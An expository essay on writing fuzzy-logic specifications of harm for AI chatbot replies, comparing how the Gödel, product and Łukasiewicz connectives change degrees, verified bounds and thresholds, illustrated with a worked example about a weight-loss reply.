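# Fuzzy-logic specifications of harm: how the choice of "and" changes the degree and the guarantee

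## What does it mean to give "harmful" a degree and verify a bound on it?

Fuzzy logic is a family of logics in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1, instead of only true or false. It grew out of the theory of fuzzy sets, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965. A fuzzy-logic specification of harm gives an AI system's reply a degree for each word such as "harmful" or "manipulative", and uses these degrees to compute how well the reply meets a requirement like "not manipulative and not harmful". One can then try to prove a bound on the result, for instance that it is at least 0.5 for every input in a certain set.

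Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to lose weight before his sister's wedding in ten days. The reply outlines a five-day fast, tells him to see a doctor first, and adds that he won't want to be the one everybody crops out of the photographs. Two sensible people could both understand the reply correctly and still disagree about whether it is harmful, because a five-day fast is dangerous for some people and merely unpleasant for others, and the advice to see a doctor makes the reply somewhat less harmful. They could also disagree about whether it is manipulative, because it contains one jab at his vanity, of a kind a friend might make.

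Philosophers call this a borderline case: one where a predicate neither clearly applies nor fails to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes cases that more information would settle from cases that no inquiry could settle. The wedding reply is uncertain in both ways. Finding out whether the man has diabetes would change the verdict. But even if we knew that he would spend two days dizzy and irritable and then recover, no amount of medical knowledge would settle whether that counts as "harmful".

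People who build safety filters often meet such replies. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) adds a third label, "controversial", between "safe" and "unsafe", for content whose harmfulness may depend on context or may be disputed between applications. An operator can run the filter in strict mode, which counts controversial content as unsafe, or in loose mode, which counts it as safe. On ToxicChat, a public set of test prompts, the largest filter scored 82.8 in loose mode and 68.9 in strict mode (on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both false alarms and misses). On another set, Aegis, it scored 76.0 in loose mode and 91.4 in strict mode. Most likely, the people who labelled the two sets drew the line in different places. If so, a filter with one fixed line will fit at least one group's labels poorly.

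Other builders use finer scales. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) contains a 1-to-5 rubric for how far a reply fulfils a harmful request, with refusals at 1, "partial or hedged fulfillment" at 3 and complete, usable instructions at 5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) sorts unsafe replies into four levels of harmfulness, from negligible to high. The commercial filters that *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) describes compute a single risk score and block whatever exceeds a threshold.

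A degree puts all such judgements on one scale, from 0 if a statement such as "this reply is harmful" clearly does not apply to 1 if it clearly does, with borderline cases in between. For example, a specifier (the person who writes the requirement) could turn the five-point rubric into degrees by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4, so that grade 3 becomes 0.5. This assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, which the rubric does not guarantee.

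With degrees, a trivial difference no longer decides whether something counts as harmful. If the line is drawn sharply at five days, a five-day fast is harmful and a fast an hour shorter is not. The philosopher Nicholas Smith holds that statements of the same form about indistinguishable objects should be close in truth. A scale of degrees can satisfy this requirement, unlike a scheme with only two truth values. Degrees also distinguish near misses from gross failures, and they let an operator choose the threshold later to suit the product.

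Suppose the grader rates the wedding reply manipulative to degree 0.3 and harmful to degree 0.4. Both the reply and the numbers are illustrative.

### Combining the clauses

"Not manipulative and not harmful" is a compound specification, a requirement that combines clauses using "and", "or", "not" or "if". The usual way to handle "not" is standard negation, which subtracts the degree from 1, so the wedding reply is not manipulative to degree 0.7 and not harmful to degree 0.6. The specification then needs a rule for "and" that combines 0.7 and 0.6 into one degree.

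Mainstream fuzzy logic is truth-functional, meaning that the degree of a compound statement depends only on the degrees of its parts. Any two replies with clause degrees of 0.7 and 0.6 get the same overall degree, even if the manipulation causes the harm in one reply and is unrelated to it in the other. This is a strong assumption, but a very convenient one, because the specifier needs only a function of two numbers.

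Not every function of two numbers deserves the name "and". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic*, the standard candidates are the t-norms (short for triangular norms), functions T(a, b) on degrees that satisfy four axioms:

- Commutativity: T(a, b) = T(b, a). The order in which the specifier lists the clauses should make no difference.
- Associativity: T(a, T(b, c)) = T(T(a, b), c). Once there is a third clause, say "not deceptive", it should not matter which two clauses one combines first.
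- Monotonicity: if a ≤ c, then T(a, b) ≤ T(c, b). Making a reply less harmful, with everything else unchanged, should never make it meet the requirement less well.
- 1 as neutral element: T(a, 1) = a. A clause that the reply clearly satisfies should leave the result to the other clauses.

These properties imply the ordinary truth table for "and". Because 1 is the neutral element, T(1, 1) = 1 and T(0, 1) = 0. T(a, 0) cannot exceed T(1, 0), which is 0, so a reply that scores 0 on one clause scores 0 on the compound, however well it does on the other clauses.

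T-norms are the standard choice, but some logicians think their axioms are too strict. Uninorms, one alternative family, have a neutral element t below 1, and every degree from t upwards counts as good enough. Someone writing a specification who treats "not harmful to degree 0.95" as a pass might prefer a uninorm.

The matching function for "or" is a t-conorm. With standard negation, it follows from the t-norm T. A reply is "manipulative or harmful" to the degree that it falls short of "not manipulative and not harmful", so the t-conorm is 1 − T(1 − a, 1 − b), where a and b are the degrees to which the reply is manipulative and harmful. Most of the literature uses one of three pairs of t-norm and t-conorm.

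| Name | "and" (t-norm) | "or" (t-conorm) |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) |
| Product | a × b | a + b − ab |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(1, a + b) |

These three are used because every continuous t-norm is an "ordinal sum" of them, meaning roughly that it can be built from rescaled copies of the three on separate stretches of the interval from 0 to 1. For the wedding reply, they give overall degrees from 0.3 to 0.6.

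### A bound for every input

Testing shows how a system did on the inputs that somebody tried. A verified bound is a proof that the degree of a specification stays at or above (or below) a stated threshold for every input in a stated set. Write φ(x) for the degree to which the system's reply to input x meets the specification, S for the set and θ for the threshold. A lower bound then reads

φ(x) ≥ θ for every x in S.

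Upper bounds need no separate treatment, because "harmful to at most 0.2" is the same claim as "not harmful to at least 0.8" under standard negation.

Fuzzy logic defines the degree of a statement that begins with "every" as the infimum of the degrees of its instances, the largest number that none of them falls below. So verifying the bound θ means proving that "every reply to an input in S meets the specification" is true to at least degree θ. One bad reply lowers that degree, no matter how many good replies there are.

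*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes the usual way to prove a property of a neural network. A query consists of the network, a condition on its input and a condition on its output. The output condition normally describes unwanted behaviour, which for a harm specification would be "the degree is below θ". A program called a verifier then looks for an input that meets both conditions. If it finds one, it answers SAT (satisfiable) and returns the input as a counterexample. If it shows that none exists, it answers UNSAT (unsatisfiable) and the bound holds.

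A verification query can include the rule for "and" along with the network. Most existing verifiers focus on ReLU networks, whose units output max(0, z) for an input z. The Łukasiewicz t-norm, max(0, a + b − 1), is one such unit, and min(a, b) equals a − max(0, a − b). A ReLU network cannot multiply two varying degrees exactly, so a specifier who wants the product t-norm needs a different verifier or an approximation.

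Defining the set S is harder than doing the arithmetic. Kezins (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, points out that "harmful behavior" has no natural specification in a space of discrete texts. Verifiers in other fields often take S to be a small ball of numerical perturbations around one input, which has no meaning for text. Kezins therefore works with the internal representations of guardrail classifiers, the models that screen prompts for harm. He encloses the representations of known harmful prompts in a convex region and checks whether the classifier flags every point in it. Because the classifier's last step is monotonic, checking the worst point is enough to verify the whole region. Across three classifiers that he trained to detect toxicity, every box-shaped region was SAT, although the classifiers did well on ordinary test metrics. A box around known prompts presumably also contains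 points that no actual prompt produces, so a counterexample there need not correspond to a toxic prompt that the classifier misses. Even an UNSAT result would have applied only to the box, with "harmful" defined as "inside the box".

For every verified bound, the proof covers the computed number but takes as given the degree for each clause and the rule for combining those degrees. A classifier, rubric or person assigned the degrees, for example by rating the wedding reply 0.4 for harm rather than 0.6. *Weighted defeasible knowledge bases and a multipreference semantics* (2020) makes the dependence on the combining rule explicit. There, checking whether "every C is a D" holds to at least degree α, over a finite set of inputs to a neural network, depends on the choice of t-norm and of a function for "if".

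In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) describe a care robot that should not open the curtains on an undressed user unless she is highly distressed. The user assigns degrees to her clothes (0.4 for a top, 0.5 for a skirt or trousers, 1 for a dress, 0.1 for socks) and sets a threshold of 0.8 for counting as dressed. The formula adds up the best degree in each category of clothing, so a T-shirt and trousers make 0.9 and the robot opens the curtains. If she had put trousers at 0.3, the sum would be 0.7 and the curtains would stay shut. They would also stay shut if the robot took the maximum across categories, which Assadi and Inverardi elsewhere call the best way to represent being dressed, because the same outfit would then make 0.5. Under any of these schemes, someone could correctly prove that the curtains never open on a calm user who scores below 0.8, but the proof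 would not show whether she minds when they do open.

Most logicians do not regard assigning the degrees as their job. Marra (2013), in *The Problem of Artificial Precision in Theories of Vagueness*, quotes Petr Hájek, whose 1998 monograph established the mathematical study of fuzzy logic, as saying that the field concerns sound inference, "surely not techniques of ascribing concrete truth degrees to concrete propositions". The problem in Marra's title is an old complaint that nothing could settle whether a coat is red to degree 0.322 rather than 0.321. Marra answers that the logic alone never commits anyone to such a number. Someone has to add it as a factual assumption, which is a very strong one because it excludes every other value.

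It is often more honest to assume only that the degree lies in a range. If the specifier says only that the wedding reply is "harmful to between 0.3 and 0.5", then "not harmful" lies between 0.5 and 0.7. By monotonicity, the compound is lowest when that clause is at 0.5, so a lower bound verified at 0.5 holds for the whole range.

"Verification" can also mean checking a set of rules for defects. In *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, Dyoub and Lisi (2025) write rules for ethical decisions in fuzzy logic, then search the rule base for gaps, contradictions, circular chains and redundant rules. This is worth doing, but it doesn't put a bound on any degree.

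### What a degree of one half might mean

Suppose the grader had given the wedding reply 0.5 for harm. At least three different things could stand behind that number.

A degree of 0.5 could mean partial truth, so that "this reply is harmful" is half true and there is nothing further to find out. Fuzzy logicians usually have this reading in mind. Robin Giles made it more concrete in 1974 with a betting game. Each basic statement comes with an experiment that may fail, and whoever asserts the statement pays a dollar if it does. Asserting a basic statement of degree 0.5 then costs fifty cents on average. Two players reduce compound assertions to basic ones by fixed rules, and if both play rationally, the expected loss on a compound is 1 minus its degree in Łukasiewicz logic.

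The degree could instead be the share of permissible sharp definitions under which something is harmful. For example, ten defensible content policies might each set a different limit on unsupervised fasting, from one day to ten, and count any longer fast as harmful. A five-day fast is harmful under four of them, so its degree is 0.4, as in the running example. Philosophers call each such way of drawing the line a precisification. The Qwen Team used a related but cruder method, training one classifier to be strict and another to be loose, and labelling whatever the two disagreed about as "controversial".

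The degree could also be a probability. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* recounts that the mathematician Émile Borel argued in 1907 that speakers differ in how they apply vague words, and that representing these words requires probability. On that view, 0.5 is the chance that a speaker would call the reply harmful. Epistemicists, who believe that vague words have sharp boundaries we cannot know, would read it as the chance that the reply is on the harmful side of the boundary. Assadi and Inverardi reject probability for their robot, giving the example that in winter a user is more likely to be wearing socks than a sundress, even though the sundress makes her fully dressed and the socks hardly count toward being dressed.

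Published scales do not always keep these apart. The four levels in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* combine the severity of the content with the likelihood of real-world harm, so a middle grade could mean a severe but unlikely harm or a modest but nearly certain one. This may matter little for a single clause, since a threshold works the same way on any of these numbers. For compound clauses, partial truth is at least compatible with computing "and" by a t-norm, whereas two probabilities do not in general determine the probability that both statements hold. Shares have the same problem unless the definitions have the same order from lenient to strict on every predicate, in which case the Gödel rule gives the right share. Any guarantee about "not manipulative and not harmful" therefore depends on whether the grader meant 0.3 and 0.4 as degrees of truth, probabilities or shares.

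## What degree does each connective give to "not manipulative and not harmful"?

The wedding reply is not manipulative to degree 0.7 and not harmful to degree 0.6. The Gödel rule for "and" takes the smaller number, 0.6. The product rule gives 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the Łukasiewicz rule gives 0.7 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.3. An operator who requires at least 0.5 would let the reply through under the Gödel rule and block it under the other two, even though the judgments about the fast and the remark on the photographs are the same under all three. These degrees, like those in the other worked examples, are illustrations.

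The three results always come in this order. Multiplying a degree by a number no greater than 1 cannot raise it, so a × b never exceeds min(a, b). To compare the product rule with the Łukasiewicz rule, subtract:

ab − (a + b − 1) = (1 − a)(1 − b).

The right-hand side is never negative, so the product never falls below the Łukasiewicz result. The gap between the two results is the two clauses' distances from 1 multiplied together, here 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. All three rules agree if either clause has a degree of exactly 0 or 1.

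Because of this order, if a specification joins its clauses only with "and", a proof that its degree never drops below 0.5 under the Łukasiewicz rule also holds for the product and Gödel rules. The reverse does not hold, as the wedding reply shows.

The Gödel rule is in fact the most lenient of all t-norms, because monotonicity gives T(a, b) ≤ T(a, 1) = a, and the same argument works for b. The strictest is the drastic product, which van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, list beside the standard three. It returns the smaller degree if the other is 1, and 0 otherwise. So the axioms alone say only that the wedding reply's degree lies somewhere between 0 and 0.6. The same list includes a family named after Ronald Yager,

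max(0, 1 − ((1 − a)^p + (1 − b)^p)^(1/p)),

in which the specifier chooses the number p. Setting p = 1 gives the Łukasiewicz rule, and as p grows the result approaches the Gödel rule. With p = 2 the wedding reply gets 1 − √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, which is exactly the operator's threshold.

If every pair of clause degrees were equally common, 25% of replies would reach a degree of 0.5 under the Gödel rule, about 15% under the product rule and 12.5% under the Łukasiewicz rule. Real graders probably return mostly clear verdicts, which would make disagreements between the rules rarer.

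### What moves the degree

Under the Gödel rule, the degree depends only on the worst clause. If an editor deletes the remark about the photographs, "not manipulative" rises from 0.7 to 1, but the reply's degree stays at 0.6.

The product rule multiplies the clauses' degrees, so the harm clause, at 0.6, reduces the 0.7 by 40%, to 0.42. Deleting the remark now raises the reply's degree to 0.6.

The Łukasiewicz rule adds the shortfalls, 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, and subtracts the sum from 1. Deleting the remark raises the reply's degree from 0.3 to 0.6. If the shortfalls add up to 1 or more, the result is 0, so a reply with both clauses at 0.5 gets the same degree as one that is clearly manipulative and clearly harmful.

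The rules can rank the same replies differently, so lowering the threshold for the stricter ones would not bring them into line. Suppose the chatbot has a second draft, which recommends a slightly harsher fast but leaves out the remark about his vanity. It is not manipulative to degree 1 and not harmful to degree 0.55, so all three rules give it 0.55. The original gets 0.6 under the Gödel rule, 0.42 under the product rule and 0.3 under the Łukasiewicz rule. A chatbot that sends the higher-scoring draft would therefore send the original under the Gödel rule and the second draft under the other two. The product and Łukasiewicz rules can also rank two replies differently. A reply with clauses at 0.5 and 0.5 gets 0.25 under the product rule and 0 under the Łukasiewicz rule, while a reply with clauses at 1 and 0.2 gets 0.2 under both, so the first ranks higher under the product rule and the second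 under the Łukasiewicz rule.

People who train neural networks on logical rules call a connective shadow-lifting if raising the degree of one clause raises the degree of the compound. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (2023) reports that multiplication has this property and the minimum (the Gödel rule) does not. *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (2024) reports, from a machine-checked comparison, that the Łukasiewicz rule also lacks it, which fits the way that rule stays at 0 over a range of degrees. The Gödel rule is instead idempotent, meaning that two clauses of degree a give a compound of degree a.

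No t-norm has both properties. If T(a, a) = a for every a, then monotonicity gives T(a, b) ≥ a for any b ≥ a. T(a, b) also can't exceed a, so T must be the minimum. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) gives a longer comparison that includes logics outside the t-norm family, and none of them has every property one would want.

So the specifier has to decide what the clauses are for. In *T-Norm Operators for EU AI Act Compliance Classification*, Laabs (2026) asks lawyers, without any mathematics, whether the legal rule requires strong, joint confirmation of all its conditions or only that each condition separately reaches a reasonable level. He matches joint confirmation with the Łukasiewicz and product rules, and separate levels with the Gödel rule. The same question applies to harm. The Gödel rule is the wrong choice for someone who thinks a reply slightly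 off on every clause is worse than a reply slightly off on one.

### Adding clauses

A real content policy has more than two clauses. The connectives are associative, so the specifier can add clauses one at a time. For n clauses, they give the minimum of the degrees, the product of the degrees, and 1 minus the sum of the degrees' shortfalls from 1 (or 0 if that is negative). The table shows the results for a reply that very nearly satisfies every clause.

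| Illustration | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| "and", 10 clauses at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| "and", 20 clauses at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0 |
| "or", 10 faults at 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| "or", 20 faults at 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 1 |

Under the Łukasiewicz rule, a reply that a grader would pass on each of twenty clauses can still score 0. For n clauses, Van Krieken and colleagues give the condition that the result is above 0 only if the average clause degree is above (n − 1)/n, which is 0.95 for twenty clauses. If all combinations of degrees were equally common, 1/n! of them would meet this condition, which is half for two clauses and about one in 3.6 million for ten.

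The product is 0 only if some clause is 0, but it shrinks as clauses are added, and with very many it can fall below the smallest positive number a computer can represent. The usual remedy is to add the logarithms of the degrees instead of multiplying the degrees.

Under the product and Łukasiewicz rules, a threshold set for a short specification therefore doesn't carry over to a long one. For twenty clauses with equal degrees to reach 0.5 together, each must reach 0.5 under the Gödel rule, about 0.966 under the product rule and 0.975 under the Łukasiewicz rule. If a team adds a clause to its policy every time something goes wrong but keeps the same threshold, it also raises the degree each old clause needs, unless it uses the Gödel rule.

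This erosion is sometimes correct. Zhang and Alanwar (2026), in *Differentiable Fuzzy Inference Layer*, report that a language model asked to interpret "most of most students passed" typically answers "most", although the proportion is closer to "some". They add a component to the model that multiplies a proportion by about 0.78 for each "most of". Each one therefore lowers the result, which is right because a fraction of a fraction is smaller. With harm, I think whether the erosion is correct depends on whether the clauses are about different things. Ten small, separate risks plausibly add up. But if the specifier splits "not manipulative" into "no flattery", "no shaming" and "no appeals to vanity", the one remark about the photographs may lower all three, and the product and Łukasiewicz rules will then count it three times.

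Averaging the clauses keeps the degree from falling just because there are more of them. Van Krieken and colleagues derive the average from the Łukasiewicz rule by dropping the cut-off at 0 and rescaling the result. The wedding reply then gets 0.65, and any number of clauses at 0.95 gives 0.95. But nineteen clauses at 1 and one at 0 also give 0.95, so a polite, honest and well-organised set of instructions for poisoning a neighbour could score that high. The average is not a t-norm, since 1 is not its neutral element.

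### "Or"

The wedding reply is manipulative to degree 0.3 and harmful to degree 0.4, so it is "manipulative or harmful" to degree 0.4 under the Gödel rule, 0.58 under the product rule and 0.7 under the Łukasiewicz rule. Each number is 1 minus the degree that the same rule gives to "not manipulative and not harmful", so the order of the rules is reversed. As long as "or" joins only faults, the higher degree is the stricter one, and the Łukasiewicz rule is still the strictest of the three.

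A requirement can also contain "or", for example that a reply about fasting "warns of the risks or refers the user to a professional". The wedding reply hints at the risks (0.4) and tells the man to see a doctor without saying why (0.6). The Gödel rule gives 0.6 and the product rule gives 0.76. The Łukasiewicz rule gives 1, so this reply counts as fully compliant even though it only partly meets each alternative.

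If the specification requires both this and "not manipulative" (0.7), the Gödel rule gives 0.6, the product rule 0.53 and the Łukasiewicz rule 0.7. With a threshold of 0.65, only the Łukasiewicz rule would let the reply through, the opposite of what happened with "and" alone. Which of the three rules is the cautious choice therefore depends on which connectives the specification uses and where.

### "Not"

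So far, "not" has meant 1 minus the degree. But a t-norm T also defines its own "not", called the residual negation. It gives "not harmful" the highest degree for which "harmful and not harmful" still has degree 0. If "harmful" has degree a, then "not harmful" has as its degree the largest z for which T(a, z) = 0.

Under the Łukasiewicz rule, T(a, z) is 0 as long as a + z is at most 1, so the largest such z is 1 − a, and the residual negation is the standard one. Under the Gödel rule, if a is above 0, min(a, z) is 0 only when z is 0, and the same holds for multiplication. Under both of these rules, a reply that is harmful to degree 0 is "not harmful" to degree 1, and a reply that is harmful to any higher degree, even 0.01, is "not harmful" to degree 0.

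The residual negation is useless for most graders. Van Krieken and colleagues point out that neural classifiers usually end in a function whose output lies strictly between 0 and 1, so a pancake recipe and the wedding reply would both be "not harmful" to degree 0. Applying the negation twice is no better, because a reply that is harmful to degree 0.01 is then "not not harmful" to degree 1.

So engineers who use the Gödel or product rule nearly always replace the logic's own negation with standard negation. Van Krieken and colleagues use only standard negation because it is continuous and intuitive and has simple derivatives. *Evaluating Relaxations of Logic for Neural Networks* (2021) makes the same substitution because the residual negation jumps from 1 to 0, and training by small adjustments needs functions without such jumps. *Higher-Order Quadripolar Argumentation Framework and Encoded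 Semantics* (2026), a work on formal argumentation, uses standard negation in all three logics but keeps each logic's own "if". The usual "or" also depends on standard negation. If one derived "or" from "and" with the Gödel residual negation instead, any reply with a trace of manipulation would be "manipulative or harmful" to degree 1.

Coniglio, Esteva and colleagues (2021), in *Degree-preserving Gödel logics with an involution*, work with a Gödel logic that has both negations and show that together they define a further operator, usually written Δ. It is 1 if a statement has degree 1 and 0 otherwise, so it can be read as "clearly". Applying Δ to a statement gives the residual negation of its standard negation. The residual "not harmful" is therefore the same as "clearly not harmful" with standard negation. Someone who wants zero tolerance for one clause, say on content that sexualises children,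 could reasonably use the residual negation there and standard negation everywhere else, provided the grader can return a 0.

The drawbacks of adding standard negation are that a contradiction such as "harmful and not harmful" can have a degree above 0, and that the specifier may need numerical degrees instead of just a ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gödel logic is the only t-norm logic in which whether a formula holds depends only on the order of the degrees, not on their values. A grader who could only rank statements would therefore have enough information. Once "not harmful" is 1 minus "harmful", a ranking is still enough to compare it with "not manipulative", but comparing it with "the reply is helpful" takes actual numbers.

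### "If"

Many rules about harm are conditional, such as "if the user is vulnerable, the reply is not manipulative". If the man has mentioned that he often skips meals, the grader might rate him vulnerable to degree 0.8, while "the reply is not manipulative" still has degree 0.7.

The "if" that a t-norm generates is its residuum. Its definition is

a ⇒ b = the largest z for which T(a, z) ≤ b.

The conditional "if the user is vulnerable, then the reply is not manipulative" has the highest degree that, when combined with the degree of "the user is vulnerable", does not exceed the degree of "the reply is not manipulative". Residual negation is the special case in which the degree b of the consequent is 0, so "not A" means "if A, then something completely false".

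The Gödel rule requires min(0.8, z) ≤ 0.7, so z is at most 0.7. The product rule requires 0.8 × z ≤ 0.7, so z is at most 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875. The Łukasiewicz rule requires 0.8 + z − 1 ≤ 0.7, so z is at most 0.9. The Łukasiewicz rule is now the most lenient, because a stricter "and" allows a larger z.

If a is at or below b, all three give 1. Under a residuum, then, a reply fully satisfies the rule if it is at least as free of manipulation as the user is vulnerable. For a user who is vulnerable to degree 0.3, a reply that is "not manipulative" to degree 0.3 is enough, which not every specifier would want.

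The Gödel residuum is also discontinuous. When the reply has degree 0.7, the conditional has degree 1 for a user rated 0.70 for vulnerability, but only 0.7 for a user rated 0.71. For the second user, the product residuum gives about 0.986 and the Łukasiewicz residuum gives 0.99. The Gödel "if" therefore lets a trivial difference decide the verdict, which degrees were supposed to prevent. Łukasiewicz logic is the only t-norm logic in which every connective, including "if", is continuous.

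Another common way to compute "if A, then B" is as "not A, or B", and Van Krieken and colleagues tabulate both kinds. For the vulnerable man, "not A, or B" gives 0.7 with the Gödel "or", 0.76 with the product "or" and 0.9 with the Łukasiewicz "or". The Łukasiewicz value always equals that of the residuum, because the two formulas are the same function. The product values differ here, with 0.875 for the residuum and 0.76 for "not A, or B". The Gödel values agree here, but not in general. If the user were vulnerable to degree 0.6 and the reply not manipulative to degree 0.6, the Gödel residuum would be 1 and "not A, or B" would give 0.6. A specification that contains "if" therefore needs to state which formula it uses, as well as which t-norm.

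### Two kinds of "and" in one logic

Specifying Łukasiewicz logic does not settle the degree of the wedding reply, because that logic has two conjunctions. The strong conjunction, written &, is the Łukasiewicz t-norm and gives 0.3. The weak conjunction, written ∧, is the minimum and gives 0.6.

Weak conjunction can be defined from strong conjunction and implication, because the minimum of a and b equals a & (a ⇒ b) for every continuous t-norm. In the Łukasiewicz example, 0.7 ⇒ 0.6 is 0.9, and the strong conjunction of 0.7 and 0.9 is 0.7 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.6, the minimum of 0.7 and 0.6. Product logic therefore also has both conjunctions. In Gödel logic the two are the same.

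Joseph Goguen's original semantics for fuzzy logic had only min, max and 1 − x. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, logicians found this too limited to model much of reasoning. They later added the strong conjunction to capture the intuition that using a partly true assumption twice may lower the degree of truth more than using it once.

In Giles's betting game, someone who asserts the weak conjunction lets the opponent choose which half to test. The opponent picks "not harmful", where the expected loss is 40 cents, so the degree is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Someone who asserts the strong conjunction must defend both halves and expects to lose 30 cents on "not manipulative" and 40 on "not harmful", so the degree is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

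A specification can use both connectives. A specifier might think that small amounts of manipulation and deception compound each other, while harm is a separate matter, and so write (not manipulative & not deceptive) ∧ not harmful. If the wedding reply is also "not deceptive" to degree 0.8, this comes to min(0.7 + 0.8 − 1, 0.6) = 0.5. Laabs likewise allows for legal rules in which some conditions must hold jointly and others only to a moderate level.

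The mixture can also be built into a single t-norm, as an ordinal sum. This uses a chosen interval of the scale, say from 0.5 to 1. When the degrees of both clauses lie in that interval, the ordinal sum rescales them to run from 0 to 1, applies one of the three rules, and scales the result back. Otherwise, it takes the minimum. With the product rule on this interval, the wedding reply's 0.7 and 0.6 become 0.4 and 0.2, their product is 0.08, and scaling back gives 0.54.

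If an operator sets the threshold at 0.5, a reply passes under this t-norm exactly when every clause reaches 0.5, however many clauses there are, just as under the Gödel rule. Among the replies that pass, though, each further shortfall still lowers the degree. Ten clauses at 0.95 give 0.67, and twenty give 0.56. The drawback is that the specifier has to choose where the stretch begins, and choose again if the threshold moves.

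The pieces of an ordinal sum may also be distorted copies of the standard rules, which links the choice of "and" to the grader's scale. Yager's rule with p = 2 is the Łukasiewicz rule applied to regraded clauses. Squaring each clause's shortfall from 1 changes 0.7 to 0.91 and 0.6 to 0.84. The Łukasiewicz rule then gives 0.75, and undoing the regrading gives 0.5, the same as Yager's rule applied directly. So a specifier who is unsure whether a mild jab at someone's vanity deserves 0.7 or 0.91 is, in effect, also unsure which t-norm to use. The Gödel rule avoids this problem because the smaller of two degrees stays the smaller under any regrading that preserves their order.

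## Why can "harmful and not harmful" come out half true, and does another connective help?

"This reply is harmful and not harmful" should be false of every reply, and "this reply is harmful or not harmful" should be true of every reply, whatever one thinks about five-day fasts. Now suppose the grader finds the wedding reply exactly borderline and rates it harmful to degree 0.5. Standard negation makes it "not harmful" to degree 0.5 as well. The three rules then give these results (the degrees here and in the later examples are illustrations):

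| Statement | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| "harmful and not harmful" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| "harmful or not harmful" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

When the degree of harm is 0.5, the Gödel rule makes "harmful and not harmful" and "harmful or not harmful" both half true. The product rule gives them different degrees, but neither matches ordinary logic. Only the Łukasiewicz rule agrees with ordinary logic, making the first statement false and the second true.

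If a reply is harmful to degree a, "harmful and not harmful" gets min(a, 1 − a) under the Gödel rule and a(1 − a) under the product rule. Both are 0 for clear cases and largest at 0.5, so the problem affects borderline replies, which are the reason the specifier wanted degrees. At the 0.4 of the running example, "harmful or not harmful" gets 0.6 under the Gödel rule and 0.76 under the product rule. An operator who required 0.8 would block the wedding reply under either rule, although every reply meets this requirement in classical logic. Averaging the clauses, which looked attractive for long specifications, does worse. The average of a and 1 − a is always 0.5, so even a pancake recipe is "harmful and not harmful" to degree 0.5.

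*Logics of formal inconsistency arising from systems of fuzzy logic* (2013) describes a view of vagueness as an excess of truth, on which a statement and its negation can both be true to some extent in a borderline case. On this view, min(a, 1 − a) is a sensible measure of how borderline a reply is, and an operator could use it to pick out replies for human review.

A half-true contradiction makes much less sense as part of a requirement. A long policy with many authors can contain one by accident, with its parts spread across different clauses. Suppose one clause blocks manipulative replies, and somebody later adds an exception for manipulative replies that are "merely persuasive", which another page defines as "influencing without manipulating". No reply should qualify for the exception, since it would have to be both manipulative and not manipulative. But under the Gödel rule, a reply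 that is manipulative to degree 0.5 qualifies to degree 0.5.

### Pink, red and small

The best-known objection to such results comes from the philosopher Kit Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975). Fine starts with the simplest truth-functional treatment of vagueness, which adds the value "indefinite" to "true" and "false". "Yul Brynner is bald" is true, "Mick Jagger is bald" is false, and "Herbert is bald" is indefinite if Herbert is a borderline case. The truth table for "and" then has to cover conjunctions with indefinite parts.

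Fine considers two conditions on such a table. If every part is true or false, the table should agree with classical logic. If a compound already has a definite truth value, making its indefinite parts more precise should not change that value. More than one table meets both conditions. The most cautious makes a compound indefinite whenever any part is indefinite. The most generous gives a compound a definite value whenever the conditions allow. For example, it makes "indefinite and false" false, because the compound would be false whichever way the indefinite part turned out.

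If a blob is on the border between pink and red, "the blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indefinite. But "the blob is pink and red" is false, since the two colours exclude each other. Even the generous table makes this conjunction indefinite, because each part, taken alone, could still turn out true.

No other truth table for "and" would help, even one that breaks both conditions. If a blob is on the border between pink and red, "the blob is pink and pink" is indefinite, because it means only that the blob is pink, but "the blob is pink and red" is false. Both sentences have two indefinite parts, and a truth table can return only one value for that combination. If the blob is also borderline small, "pink and small" is indefinite too, although its parts have the same values as those of "pink and red". Fine explains the difference by the ways one could draw precise boundaries for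 the words. Some permissible boundaries make the blob clearly both pink and small, but none make it clearly both pink and red.

Fine finds the same problem in the other connectives. "Pink or red" is true of the blob if the two words divide the available colours between them, but "pink or pink" is indefinite. "If the blob is pink, it is not red" is true, but "if the blob is pink, it is not pink" presumably isn't. Fuzzy logic handles sentences like the last one badly if it combines a residuum with standard negation. A residuum gives 1 whenever the second part has a degree at least as high as the first, so under all three rules, "if the wedding reply is harmful, then it is not harmful" has degree 1 for any degree of harm up to 0.5.

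Fine's example for "all" is a group of pretenders to a throne, each a borderline case of a rightful monarch. "All the pretenders are the rightful monarch" is false, although every instance is indefinite. Fuzzy logic takes the infimum of the instances, so if each pretender is the rightful monarch to degree 0.5, the whole sentence gets 0.5. Verified bounds also rely on this infimum for "all". If a chatbot writes five drafts and each is "the least harmful of the five" to degree 0.5, then "every draft is the least harmful of the five" also has degree 0.5, whichever t-norm the specifier chooses.

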